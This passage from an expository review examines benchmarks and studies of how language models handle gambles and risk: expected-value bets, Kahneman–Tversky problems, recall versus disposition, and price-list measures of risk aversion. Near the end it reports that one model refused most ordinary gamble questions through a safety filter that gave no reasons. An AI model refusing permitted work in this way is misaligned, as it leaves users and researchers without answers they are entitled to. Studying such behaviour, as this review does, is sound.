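The right answer is heads. In half of the questions, the speaker instead stands to win the pen and lose the diamond. She should not bet in that case, because her expected loss is $49 if she bets on the pen's side and $550 if she bets on the diamond's side.

The simpler scoring method takes the answer with the highest score. Say a model gives heads 0.8, tails 0.6 and not betting 0.4. Its answer is heads, which is correct. The other method accepts every answer that scores above a threshold, so a model can choose several answers or none. A model that chooses both heads and tails splits its wager between them, for an expected gain of $199.50. Tang and Kejriwal marked the chosen answers by three standards. The strict standard accepts only the best answer on its own. The others accept any coherent choice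 with a positive expected gain, or with one that is at least zero. The same three scores can therefore produce very different marks:

| Threshold | Answers chosen | Strict | Positive gain | Gain of at least zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.7 | Heads | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.5 | Heads and tails | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 0.3 | All three | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

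For each model and standard, the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on questions about other objects. A model that chose only "don't bet" in this example would be right by the last standard and wrong by the other two.

The question is ambiguous because the article's main text and appendix describe different rules. In the main text, anyone who bets wins the diamond on heads and loses the pen on tails, whichever side she picks. Her choice affects only what happens to the wager. Under those rules, betting on heads and betting on tails have the same expected gain, 0.5 × (H − L − X) = $449, so both answers are right, but the benchmark marks tails as wrong.

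### How BERT and its relatives did

The table gives each model's accuracy by the top-answer method, averaged over the coin, dice and card versions. The last two columns are for models that Tang and Kejriwal fine-tuned on 900 bets of one version, with other objects as prizes.

| Model | Commonsense training only | Also trained to rank objects | Trained on bets, tested on the same version | Trained on bets, tested on other versions |
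|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 37% | 51% | 100% | 73% |
| RoBERTa | 34% | 27% | 98% | 68% |
| DeBERTa | 49% | 47% | 93% | 81% |
| BigBird | 40% | 34% | 94% | 65% |

No model scored above 52% in any version without training on bets. Tang and Kejriwal counted about half of these results as significantly better than the 33% expected from guessing, but 33% is too low a baseline. "Don't bet" is the right answer to half of the questions, so a model that always gives it scores 50%. The word-averaging classifier in the journal version did this even after training on bets. Five of the 24 results without training on bets were exactly 25%, the score a model would get by always betting on the same side.

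A model might also bet badly because it ranks the values of objects wrongly. If it ranks a pen above an aeroplane, betting on the side that wins the pen is reasonable. The 2022 version of the article therefore includes a measure called belief-conditioned accuracy, which determines the right answer from the model's own ranking of the two objects. In 11 of the 12 tests of models with only commonsense training, this measure was within five points of ordinary accuracy, and for models trained to rank objects the two were identical. Wrong rankings therefore don't explain the wrong bets. The journal version omits this measure.

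Training the models on one version of the bets raised their average accuracy on that version to 96%, including for objects that were not in the training questions. When the version changed, say from cards to dice, the average fell to 72%, although the odds and the right answers had not changed. Individual results varied widely. After training on coins, BigBird scored 97% on dice, while RoBERTa scored 42%. In Anderson's article, Kejriwal concluded that a model can learn to make rational decisions without understanding the general principles behind them.

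Many of the results on unfamiliar versions are close to 75%, a score that a model could get by recognizing when not to bet and otherwise always betting on the same side. It would get all of the "don't bet" questions right and half of the rest. Tang and Kejriwal found that the models were more accurate, and generalized better, on the questions where not betting is best. They suggested that the models may have learned to recognize this type of question, which always has the same answer.

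This affects how to read their finding that the models were better at avoiding an expected loss than at finding the best option. On unfamiliar versions, accuracy by the strict standard fell by more than 40% on average, but it fell less when any choice with an expected gain of at least zero counted as correct. After training on cards, BERT almost never chose a bet with a positive expected gain when the question was about coins or dice. A model that had merely learned to fall back on "don't bet" would produce the same pattern as a cautious one, because the looser standard accepts that answer in every question, as well as every answer the strict standard accepts.

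### From ChatGPT to current models

Soon afterwards, the same researchers gave ChatGPT similar bets in *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2023). It had to choose between winning a watch on heads and losing an egg on tails, or the reverse. ChatGPT replied that the two bets had the same expected value, although it had earlier agreed that a watch usually costs more than an egg. When $100 replaced the watch and $1 replaced the egg, it correctly calculated expected values of $49.50 and −$49.50. It also chose correctly between the original bets once the prompt stated a preference for the watch. ChatGPT could therefore do the arithmetic, but did not reliably apply what it knew about the objects' worth. It also violated transitivity. When told that the user preferred bet A to B and B to C, it said that the user had no preference between A and C. These were single conversations,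 so they cannot show how often ChatGPT made such errors.

Later benchmarks also used questions with right answers but covered a wider range. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divided economic rationality into many separate skills and scored 14 language models on them. Users can weight its report card to suit a particular purpose.

Many current models choose the better option almost every time. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with gains and losses of up to £12. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and the small GPT-5 nano took the gamble in 94% to 99.9% of cases when it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, taking the gamble in 83.5% of cases when it was better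 and 10.8% when it was worse. Two other models did much worse. GPT-4o mini took the gamble more than half the time even when it was the worse option, and Llama 4 Maverick took it in 32% of cases when it was better and 23% when it was worse.

### What a right answer leaves out

A high score on Tang and Kejriwal's bets shows that a model can compare expected gains when told to, but not whether it would choose by expected gain without that instruction. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested models on a slot machine that pays three times the stake and wins 30% of the time. Each dollar staked loses 10 cents on average, since 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10, so a player who goes by expected value should stop at once. The researchers added up to five pieces of text to the prompt, two of which gave the payout and the chance of winning. Across four models, 11.5% of games ended in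 bankruptcy when the prompt contained none of the five pieces, and 59% when it contained all of them. Among prompts with the same number of pieces, those with both figures led to fewer bankruptcies, so the figures did not cause the increase. But models that had the figures still kept playing.

Scoring by expected value also penalizes consistent risk aversion, which expected utility theory permits. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a study of portfolio choices, found that every model in its sample was risk-averse. The models rarely chose in cycles and respected dominance between portfolios with different average returns and levels of risk.

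Tang and Kejriwal's own bets come close to penalizing risk aversion. At the largest wager they allow, $499 in the example above, a bet on heads has an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $499. The typical student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment accepted an even bet only if the possible gain was at least slightly more than twice the possible loss, and so would have narrowly refused this one. Refusal can be scored as a mistake only because the goal stated in the question is expected gain.

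A test that scores right answers has to leave out the choices that are most informative about a model's attitude to risk. When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, neither choice was wrong, and most of Marks and Vollberg's models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of cases. They leaned towards safety, but we can't tell from these choices how strongly. A model that would give up a tenth of the expected value for certainty would answer the same way as one that picks the sure amount only to break a tie.

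A perfect score also isn't always what a user needs. Marks and Vollberg point out that an AI agent that maximizes expected returns will sometimes take risks its user finds unacceptable. An agent that adjusted to such a user would score worse than one that ignored her preferences if the test counted only the bet with the higher expected return as correct.

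## Giving language models the original problems

Most of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, unlike Tang and Kejriwal's bets, don't tell the chooser to maximize expected gains. Researchers who give a language model these problems therefore compare its answers with the choices most people made, or with those that expected utility theory permits. A match with people's choices is hard to interpret, because models learn from text that includes the problems and the usual human answers.

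### GPT-3 as a participant

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) treated OpenAI's GPT-3 as a participant in a series of psychology experiments. They began with twelve vignettes (short hypothetical situations) from well-known studies. They counted an answer as human-like if it was correct or a mistake that people commonly make. If a question offered only the correct answer and the common mistake, they added a third option. GPT-3 answered six of the vignettes correctly and all twelve in a human-like way.

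These vignettes mostly tested reasoning, not choices between gambles. One describes Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but GPT-3 chose it, as people usually do. In another, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 gave the accepted answer, A and 7, which most people miss.

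Small changes to the problems produced very different answers. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. When they told it that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, then asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, it answered 20%. Its correct answers to the standard versions were therefore poor evidence that it could solve the problems.

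Binz and Schulz then gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between two gambles, taken from a recent dataset rather than from famous problems. They scored each choice by its regret, the expected value of the better gamble minus that of the chosen one. Someone who takes a sure $9 over a 50% chance of $20 has a regret of $1, so this score, like any based on expected value, counts caution as a mistake. Only the largest of the four GPT-3 models did better than random choice, and it did somewhat worse than people. On a sample of 2,500 gambles, the result held in ten of twelve versions of the prompt, which varied the instruction, the currency and the names of the options. The model's performance varied much less here than on the vignettes.

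To look for human biases, Binz and Schulz went back to Kahneman and Tversky's own contrasts. Each compares two problems in which people's preferences shift. If GPT-3 chooses a particular option with probability p₁ in one problem and p₂ in the other, the score is the log-odds ratio:

log [ (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₂ / (1 − p₂)) ]

For each contrast, a positive score meant a shift in the same direction as people's choices. GPT-3 had positive scores for three of six biases: a framing effect, a preference for certainty, and a greater sensitivity to differences between small probabilities than between larger ones. It did not show the reflection effect. Unlike people's, its choices did not depend on whether a gamble came in stages, or on whether a $10 difference separated small or large sums.

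A score can be positive without the majority switching. Random errors alone can lower a share from 80% to about 58%, as calculated earlier, which gives a log-odds ratio of about 1.06 with no change in preference. Binz and Schulz ran this test at temperature 1, so the preference for certainty could be partly due to random errors. The framing effect is harder to explain this way, because the two problems have the same final outcomes and random errors should affect both equally.

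The study drew responses in the same journal. In *Probing the psychology of AI models*, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) argued that researchers should use the methods of cognitive psychology to understand language models instead of relying only on performance benchmarks. They also discussed the pitfalls of interpreting the results, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in the letter *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, took up Binz and Schulz's own warning that GPT-3 may answer like a person because it repeats what people wrote, rather than because it processes the problem as people do.

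### Sixteen questions for twelve models

Later models did not make GPT-3's mistake about Linda. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put the original question to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, and all four answered correctly in all 100 attempts.

The Linda problem was one of sixteen questions in the study. Ten concerned beliefs, such as judgements of probability, and six concerned preferences. Bini and colleagues gave the questions to twelve models. They took a large advanced model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of four families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. They ran each question 100 times at temperature 0.5. They classed an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility theory or, for beliefs, the laws of probability. They classed it as human-like if it was irrational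 but matched the usual human answer, and as "other" if it was neither.

The table covers the six preference questions and the four large models. Each cell gives the percentage of rational answers, followed by the percentage of human-like ones.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sure $500 or a 50% chance of $1,000, as a gain and as a loss, with the same final outcomes | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
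| An even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| A sure $5 or a 0.1% chance of $5,000, as a gain and as a loss | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| A short trip to save $5 on a $15 or a $125 calculator | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| A bet on an urn with known or unknown proportions | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| $100 or, a day later, $110, starting today or in 30 days | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

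Most answers to the human-like questions follow a familiar pattern. In the first row, three models took the sure amount when the problem described gains and the gamble when it described losses. Kahneman and Tversky gave the two versions to different people, but Bini and colleagues put both in one prompt and told the model to treat them as completely separate. The three models switched even though both versions were in the same prompt, but including both also makes the published experiment easier to recognize.

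The sorting depends on debatable judgements about what counts as rational. In the first question, a model counted as rational only if it took the sure amount both times. A risk-seeking chooser who took the gamble both times would be put in the "other" group, even though her choices fit expected utility theory. The two options also have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer either and could give the human answers without violating an axiom. To tell a real preference from a way of breaking ties, researchers would have to make one option slightly better and see whether the model still switched.

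The second question has a similar problem. Most people refuse the bet, and the study counts refusal as irrational. But Rabin's argument applies to someone who would refuse it at every level of wealth. A single refusal is compatible with a utility function that is curved enough.

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Larger and newer models also gave more rational answers to the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Across the four families, the large advanced models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older ones to give a human-like answer about preferences, and 41 points more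 likely to give a rational answer about beliefs.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that training models on people's ratings of the models' answers may make their preferences more human, and that larger training sets and more computing power may help them answer questions about beliefs correctly. Better recall of published research could also produce both trends. Textbooks explain the correct answer to the Linda problem, but for many choices between gambles the best-known result is what most people chose. The third row of the table is evidence that recall is not the whole explanation. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 that people tend to take the small chance of winning $5,000 and to accept the sure $5 loss, but none of the four models ever gave that pair of answers.

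Eleven of the twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is from 2022. The preference trend also rests on six questions, and only four of them involve gambles. The trend may not have continued in the models of 2026.

Telling a model to be rational had a modest effect. Bini and colleagues added a sentence asking the models to think of themselves as rational investors who make decisions using expected utility. On average across the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. Asking them instead to think of themselves as real-world retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points for preferences and had no clear effect on beliefs.

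Longer instructions did not help. On the first three questions in the table, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility after the rational-investor sentence, but the answers did not improve. In another version, they followed the sentence with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes described there. Compared with the sentence alone, this cut rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Describing the human answers may also have made the models more likely to give them, despite the instruction to avoid them.

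### New stories with the same numbers

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote new problems so that models could not have seen them in training. Each offered three options: 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. All three have an expected value of 0.5 points. Payne put these numbers in stories about a business merger, a career change, a championship game and several international disputes. Each story had one version about an opportunity to gain and another about a threat of loss.

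Five models answered each version 25 times: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the safe option, combined across all five models.

| Story | Opportunity | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
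| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |

Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking under threat. The models followed this pattern in the championship, the maritime crisis and the border dispute. Their choices hardly changed in the merger and the trade dispute, and in the career story they took fewer risks under threat. Payne argues that this counts against simple memorization, because a model that repeated the rule that people gamble more when they face losses should have applied it to every story. Payne thinks the models acquired human rules of thumb through language and apply different rules to different kinds of story.

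A simpler explanation for the most striking results is that the two versions of a story often describe different situations. In the championship game, the team is level in one version and 15 points behind in the other, with two minutes left. A coach who is 15 points behind gains nothing by making the deficit half a point smaller, so the riskiest play makes sense. GPT-4o gave essentially this reason for choosing it. In the career story, the threat is that the person's industry is shrinking and laying off staff, which is a good reason to take a guaranteed job. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, by contrast, describes the same outcomes in both versions.

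The stated points also leave out much of what matters in the international disputes. In one answer, o3 calculated that all three options were worth 0.5 and then chose to send forces, partly because a settlement would reward the incursion and invite more. The points don't cover those consequences, so we can't read the choice as an attitude to risk. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more controlled design. Its four stories each put 600 units at risk, such as people in a disease outbreak or pieces of municipal equipment in a storm. For the models, the researchers also wrote a mirrored version of each story, with the same facts in the opposite frame.

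Payne also removed the stories altogether and gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in mathematical notation. The prompt specified a starting position s₀, which was zero in the gain version and negative in the loss version. It listed the same three options as changes Δ from that position and asked for the option with the highest expected value of V(Δ), where

V(Δ) = Δ.

The framing effect disappeared. o3 judged the options equally good in all 200 of its attempts, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. Payne concludes that the effect comes from the language of the stories.

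However, the mathematical version changed more than the language. The formula V(Δ) = Δ specifies risk neutrality, and the prompt instructs the model to maximize expected value, so indifference is the correct answer regardless of the starting position. A model with a strong framing effect could still solve this problem, just as a person who buys lottery tickets can still work out their expected value. To test whether the stories cause the effect, Payne would have needed to remove them without specifying how to value the outcomes.

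When the prompt required a single choice, both models took the sure 0.5 every time. The formula permits any of the three options, so this choice shows how the models broke the tie. Most of Marks and Vollberg's models also tended to choose the sure amount when a gamble had the same expected value.

Payne's stories show that context matters, even if they don't isolate framing. The opportunity versions all used the same numbers, but the safe option's share ranged from 40% to 89%. Translating the border dispute into French lowered it from 67.5% to 40%. A model's answer to one of these stories is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat the same odds in another.

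### Recall or disposition

A model may give the usual human answers to Kahneman and Tversky's choices between 3,000 and 4,000 because it has a human-like disposition, or only because it has learned how discussions of prospect theory usually continue. Both explanations predict the same answers, so running the original problems more times can't separate them. Recall can also hide such a disposition if a model recognizes Allais's problems and gives the consistent answers that a textbook recommends.

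Researchers can test whether a model relies on memorized wording by changing details that should not affect the answer. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) gave models the Linda problem as a worked example and, in another version, replaced Linda with a character called Bob. A model that can apply the reasoning should do equally well with either example. Suri and colleagues rewrote the Linda problem itself, with a different woman and different details, so that it would not be in the training data. According to *Meaningless is better* (2024), GPT-3.5 still failed to apply the rule that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Memory of the original wording is therefore not enough to explain the error.

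Other tests change the structure of a problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared classic probability problems with modified ones, and models did better on the classic versions. One modified problem resembled a famous puzzle whose solution is to switch. Several models recommended switching, although the right answer to the modified problem was not to switch. This is the clearest kind of evidence for recall, because a model that worked through the new problem would have no reason to give the old answer. Huang and colleagues take a similar approach to choices under risk, altering the structure of the St. Petersburg game to see whether a model's price for it remains coherent. A model that gives a modest price for the original game could just be repeating the well-known human response.

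Rewording a problem only partly controls for what a model has already learned about it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Web searches found signs of contamination in 18.1% of its science and technology questions, while tests of the models' behaviour found signs of memorization in 55.9%. The article concludes that paraphrasing deals with memorized wording, but that researchers need new material to detect knowledge a model has picked up from many sources. Models have probably learned prospect theory in this way, since many texts explain it with different examples.

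Echenique and Tserenjigmid's simulations showed that the common-ratio effect appears with only some amounts, which makes results with new numbers hard to interpret. If a model switches with the original amounts but not with new ones, it may have memorized the originals, or the new amounts might not make people switch either. A fair test needs numbers that are new to the model but still produce the effect in people.

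A model that recognizes an experiment may still fail to reproduce its result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 classic studies, including Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article, on 10 recent models. It scored agreement from 0 to 1, roughly the probability that the answers of models and people support the same conclusion. The average was only 0.397. To check for memorization, it reran two of the studies, one about how people judge side effects and one about trusting a stranger with money, with the materials paraphrased or names removed. The scores changed by at most 5.2 percentage points.

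They also asked two models to identify the source of each study. DeepSeek V3.2 recognized the side-effect study in every run and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in only 5%, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. DeepSeek recognized the trust experiment in 95% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 65%, but neither came close to the human result. In these two cases, recognizing the study was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing the human result. But neither study involves a choice between stated gambles, and the rewrites kept the original quantities and structure, so the controls provide little evidence about whether models have memorized Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

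*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which also tested gpt-oss-120b, provides more direct evidence on framing. When the prompt did not name the framing effect, the model almost always took the sure option in both the gain and loss versions, which Bini and colleagues would generally have counted as rational. When the prompt named the effect, the model took the sure option in 99.4% of answers to the gain version of the classic problem and 37.5% to the loss version. Its knowledge of how people respond was enough to produce a large framing effect, but only when the prompt named the effect.

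When the framing effect was named, the gap between the gain and loss versions was 62 percentage points in the classic problem and 79 in a newly invented, non-medical one. Recall of the published percentages should have made the classic gap larger, so the model was not simply repeating them. It may have applied the general pattern of framing effects, or identified the problem as a test and produced the result that seemed expected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used only one classic and one invented scenario, so the difference between 62 and 79 may reflect the particular stories.

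## Price lists that measure how much risk a model accepts

A single choice between a gamble and a sure amount shows which option someone prefers, but not by how much. A person who takes a sure $9 over a 50% chance of $20 might also have accepted $5, or might have refused anything below $8.50. With a price list, the researcher repeats the choice, improving one option a little each time, and records where the person switches. The switching point shows how much expected value she will give up to avoid risk. The researcher can use new numbers, so a model has no famous answer to recall, although it may still recognize the method.

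### Holt and Laury's ten choices

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people ten choices between two gambles. The safer gamble pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The payoffs are the same in every row, but the chance of the higher payoff rises by ten percentage points per row in both gambles. The last two columns of the table give the share of people whose number of safe choices equalled the row number. Row 1 includes people who made no safe choices, and row 9 includes people who made ten.

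| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Expected value of the safer gamble minus that of the riskier | Share of people, payoffs as above | Share of people, real payoffs 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.17 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | $0.83 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 30% | $0.50 | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 40% | $0.16 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 50% | −$0.18 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 60% | −$0.51 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 70% | −$0.85 | 13% | 22% |
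| 8 | 80% | −$1.18 | 3% | 11% |
| 9 | 90% | −$1.52 | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | −$1.85 | in row 9 | in row 9 |

In row 1, only someone extremely fond of risk would take the riskier gamble. The safer gamble's expected value is 16 cents higher in row 4, but the riskier one's is 18 cents higher in row 5, so a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices and then switches. Someone with square-root utility switches after six. Row 10 offers a choice between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85, so it checks whether people have understood the task.

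Holt and Laury paid people for the option they had chosen in one randomly drawn row. People made 5.2 safe choices on average, and about two-thirds made more than four. Of 212 participants, 28 went back to the safer gamble after choosing the riskier one, so Holt and Laury counted safe choices instead of looking for a single switching point.

They then multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90. Most participants made the choices for imaginary money first and for cash afterwards. The table gives the average number of safe choices.

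| Payoffs | Imaginary money | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original list | not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 times as large | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times as large | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times as large | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as real payoffs grew, but larger imaginary payoffs had almost no effect. At the highest stakes, the riskier gamble paid $346.50 or $9, and 6 of the 18 participants chose it only in row 10, where the larger prize was certain. Holt and Laury concluded that people facing imaginary payoffs can't predict how cautious they would be with real ones, which casts doubt on Kahneman and Tversky's use of hypothetical questions about large sums.

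Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that people always faced the large real payoffs after the small ones, so the order of the tasks could have caused part of the increase in safe choices. In a 2005 reply, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, Holt and Laury gave each participant only one version of the list. Multiplying the payoffs by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money and from 5.6 to 5.7 with imaginary money.

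The increase also rules out some simple utility functions. If utility is the square root of the payoff, multiplying every payoff by 20 multiplies the expected utility of both gambles by √20, so the switching point does not change. Using any other fixed power also leaves it unchanged. Holt and Laury therefore fitted a function in which people give up a larger share of the expected value to avoid risk as the stakes rise.

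### Why a risk-neutral model scores 9.5

Mikaelson and colleagues adapted the price list for language models. They kept the gamble fixed at a 50% chance of 20 Tokens and varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 Tokens.

The gamble has an expected value of 10, but a model that maximizes expected value will usually score about 9.5 because the two options tie when the sure amount is 10. A model that always takes the sure amount at that tie scores about 9.5, one that picks at random there scores 10, and one that always takes the gamble there scores 10.5.

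Most models take the sure amount when it equals the gamble's expected value. Marks and Vollberg found this in their 50:50 gambles, and again in a stock-trading task with two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. In most versions of that task, these two models chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time but declined the gamble when the expected values were equal.

A score of 9.5 is also compatible with slight risk aversion. A model that valued the gamble at 9.1 Tokens would give the same eleven answers as a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie. Mikaelson and colleagues report a 95% interval of 9.02 to 9.98 for most scores of 9.50, so this ladder cannot detect a risk premium between 0 and about −0.1. They also used a finer ladder in dollars, with steps of 2.5% of the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol, the full-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, was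 risk-neutral on that ladder about a gamble between $5 and $15. That model, at least, probably scores half a Token below the expected value in the Token version because of how it breaks ties.

### The move towards expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the Token ladder to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. They varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether they showed the model all the sure amounts together, and whether they asked it to explain its thinking first. Among the full-sized models, the average certainty equivalent across these conditions was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

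GPT-4.1 has a risk premium of −0.24, which is close to that of people. Under the median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, a 50% chance of 20 is worth about 7.5, or 25% less than its expected value of 10. GPT-5.6 is therefore less like people in this respect than GPT-4.1.

The smaller models' scores changed less steadily. The score of the smallest size, nano, fell from 8.97 in the first generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. The score of the next size up, mini, rose from 7.23 to 10.02 within one generation. Mikaelson and colleagues call 10.02 risk-seeking, but a risk-neutral model that broke ties at random would score almost the same. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes scored within half a Token of 9.49.

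The models' answers also became less sensitive to wording. The researchers tested this more thoroughly in four current models, using 37 structural and 31 semantic versions of the prompt. The structural versions present the same gamble differently, for example by writing the odds as "5 in 10 times", putting the options in a table, or adopting the style of a legal contract or a detective novel. Most of the semantic versions add a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer."

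The table gives the results in Tokens, rounded to two decimals. The row for repeated runs gives a standard deviation, and the other rows give the largest difference between certainty equivalents. For the rewrites, the difference covers the 80% of results that varied least.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
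| Structural rewrites | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Semantic rewrites | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Order of options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts shown together or separately | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

These figures are spreads, so larger numbers mean less stability. Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four models, although one sentence of the paper calls it the most stable. Just showing it the sure amounts together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by almost 1.5 Tokens.

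Some of the changes, however, are relevant to the choice. Two structural versions add the sentence "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens", which gives a cautious chooser a good reason to accept more risk. Some semantic versions say that the Tokens will buy computing credits or support a charity. A model that responds to this information is not necessarily erratic. The order of the options carries no such information, so the shift of 0.95 Tokens it caused in Opus 5 is clearer evidence of instability.

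### Calculation as an explanation

Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends occur because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. A 50% chance of winning 20 has an expected value of 10 whether the prompt reads like a contract or a detective novel. A model that relies on this calculation will therefore be risk-neutral and insensitive to wording, without having a stable attitude to risk in any deeper sense.

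If this is right, making the calculation easier should bring a model closer to risk neutrality. Early models were closer to it when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. Similarly, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models' choices followed differences in expected value much more sharply with thinking mode on than with it off. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that every model was risk-averse when it had to answer in a single token, which also fits, though that study used portfolios instead of simple gambles.

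Early models were also closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts at once. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as support, since a model can compare the amounts more easily side by side. But the models may have just switched halfway down the list. The list runs from 5 to 15, and its midpoint of 10 is the gamble's expected value, so a model that did this would look risk-neutral without calculating anything.

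Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using Token gambles for money and a set of realistic scenarios. Two other language models classified the written reasoning in the replies, including all 13,538 in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most of the older models stated the expected value in nearly all of these replies and seldom got it wrong, but then let details of the scenario override it. Newer models were more likely to ignore the scenario. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

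The older models could therefore already do the arithmetic, and the newer ones differed in how often they acted on it. This evidence depends on models' explanations of their own choices, which may not reflect how the models made those choices. It also comes mostly from scenarios with irrelevant details, and the Token ladder has almost none.

A model can give stable answers by following any fixed rule, not only by maximizing expected value. In some scenarios, a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing. Models that refused to risk that outcome gave up expected value, but rewording hardly changed their answers. Stability is therefore weak evidence that a model is maximizing expected value unless it also switches where an expected-value maximizer would.

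In a further set of gambles with no scenario, the newer Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models stayed close to risk-neutral whatever the size of the gamble. Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, were exceptions to the trend and were more cautious than their predecessors. GLM-5.2 valued a 50% chance of $400 at only about $65, although it scored a neutral 9.50 on the Token ladder.

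Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. It refused every call when it was to choose on its own behalf, even if the Tokens had no stated use, and 69% of calls when it was to choose on behalf of a human. For some of the gambles without a scenario, it refused up to a third of calls. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls on the same prompts.

Mikaelson and colleagues describe these refusals in their introduction as more extreme risk aversion. But refusing to answer is different from choosing the sure amount, and the refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons. In one scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the prompt listed the gamble first and 1% when it listed the sure option first. Mikaelson and colleagues themselves suggest that the model was reacting to the wording, and they left it out of their main analysis.

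### Higher stakes

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues varied the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times that value, with equal probability. The prompt stated the expected value, so a model did not need to calculate it. The table gives approximate risk premiums for the smallest and largest gambles.

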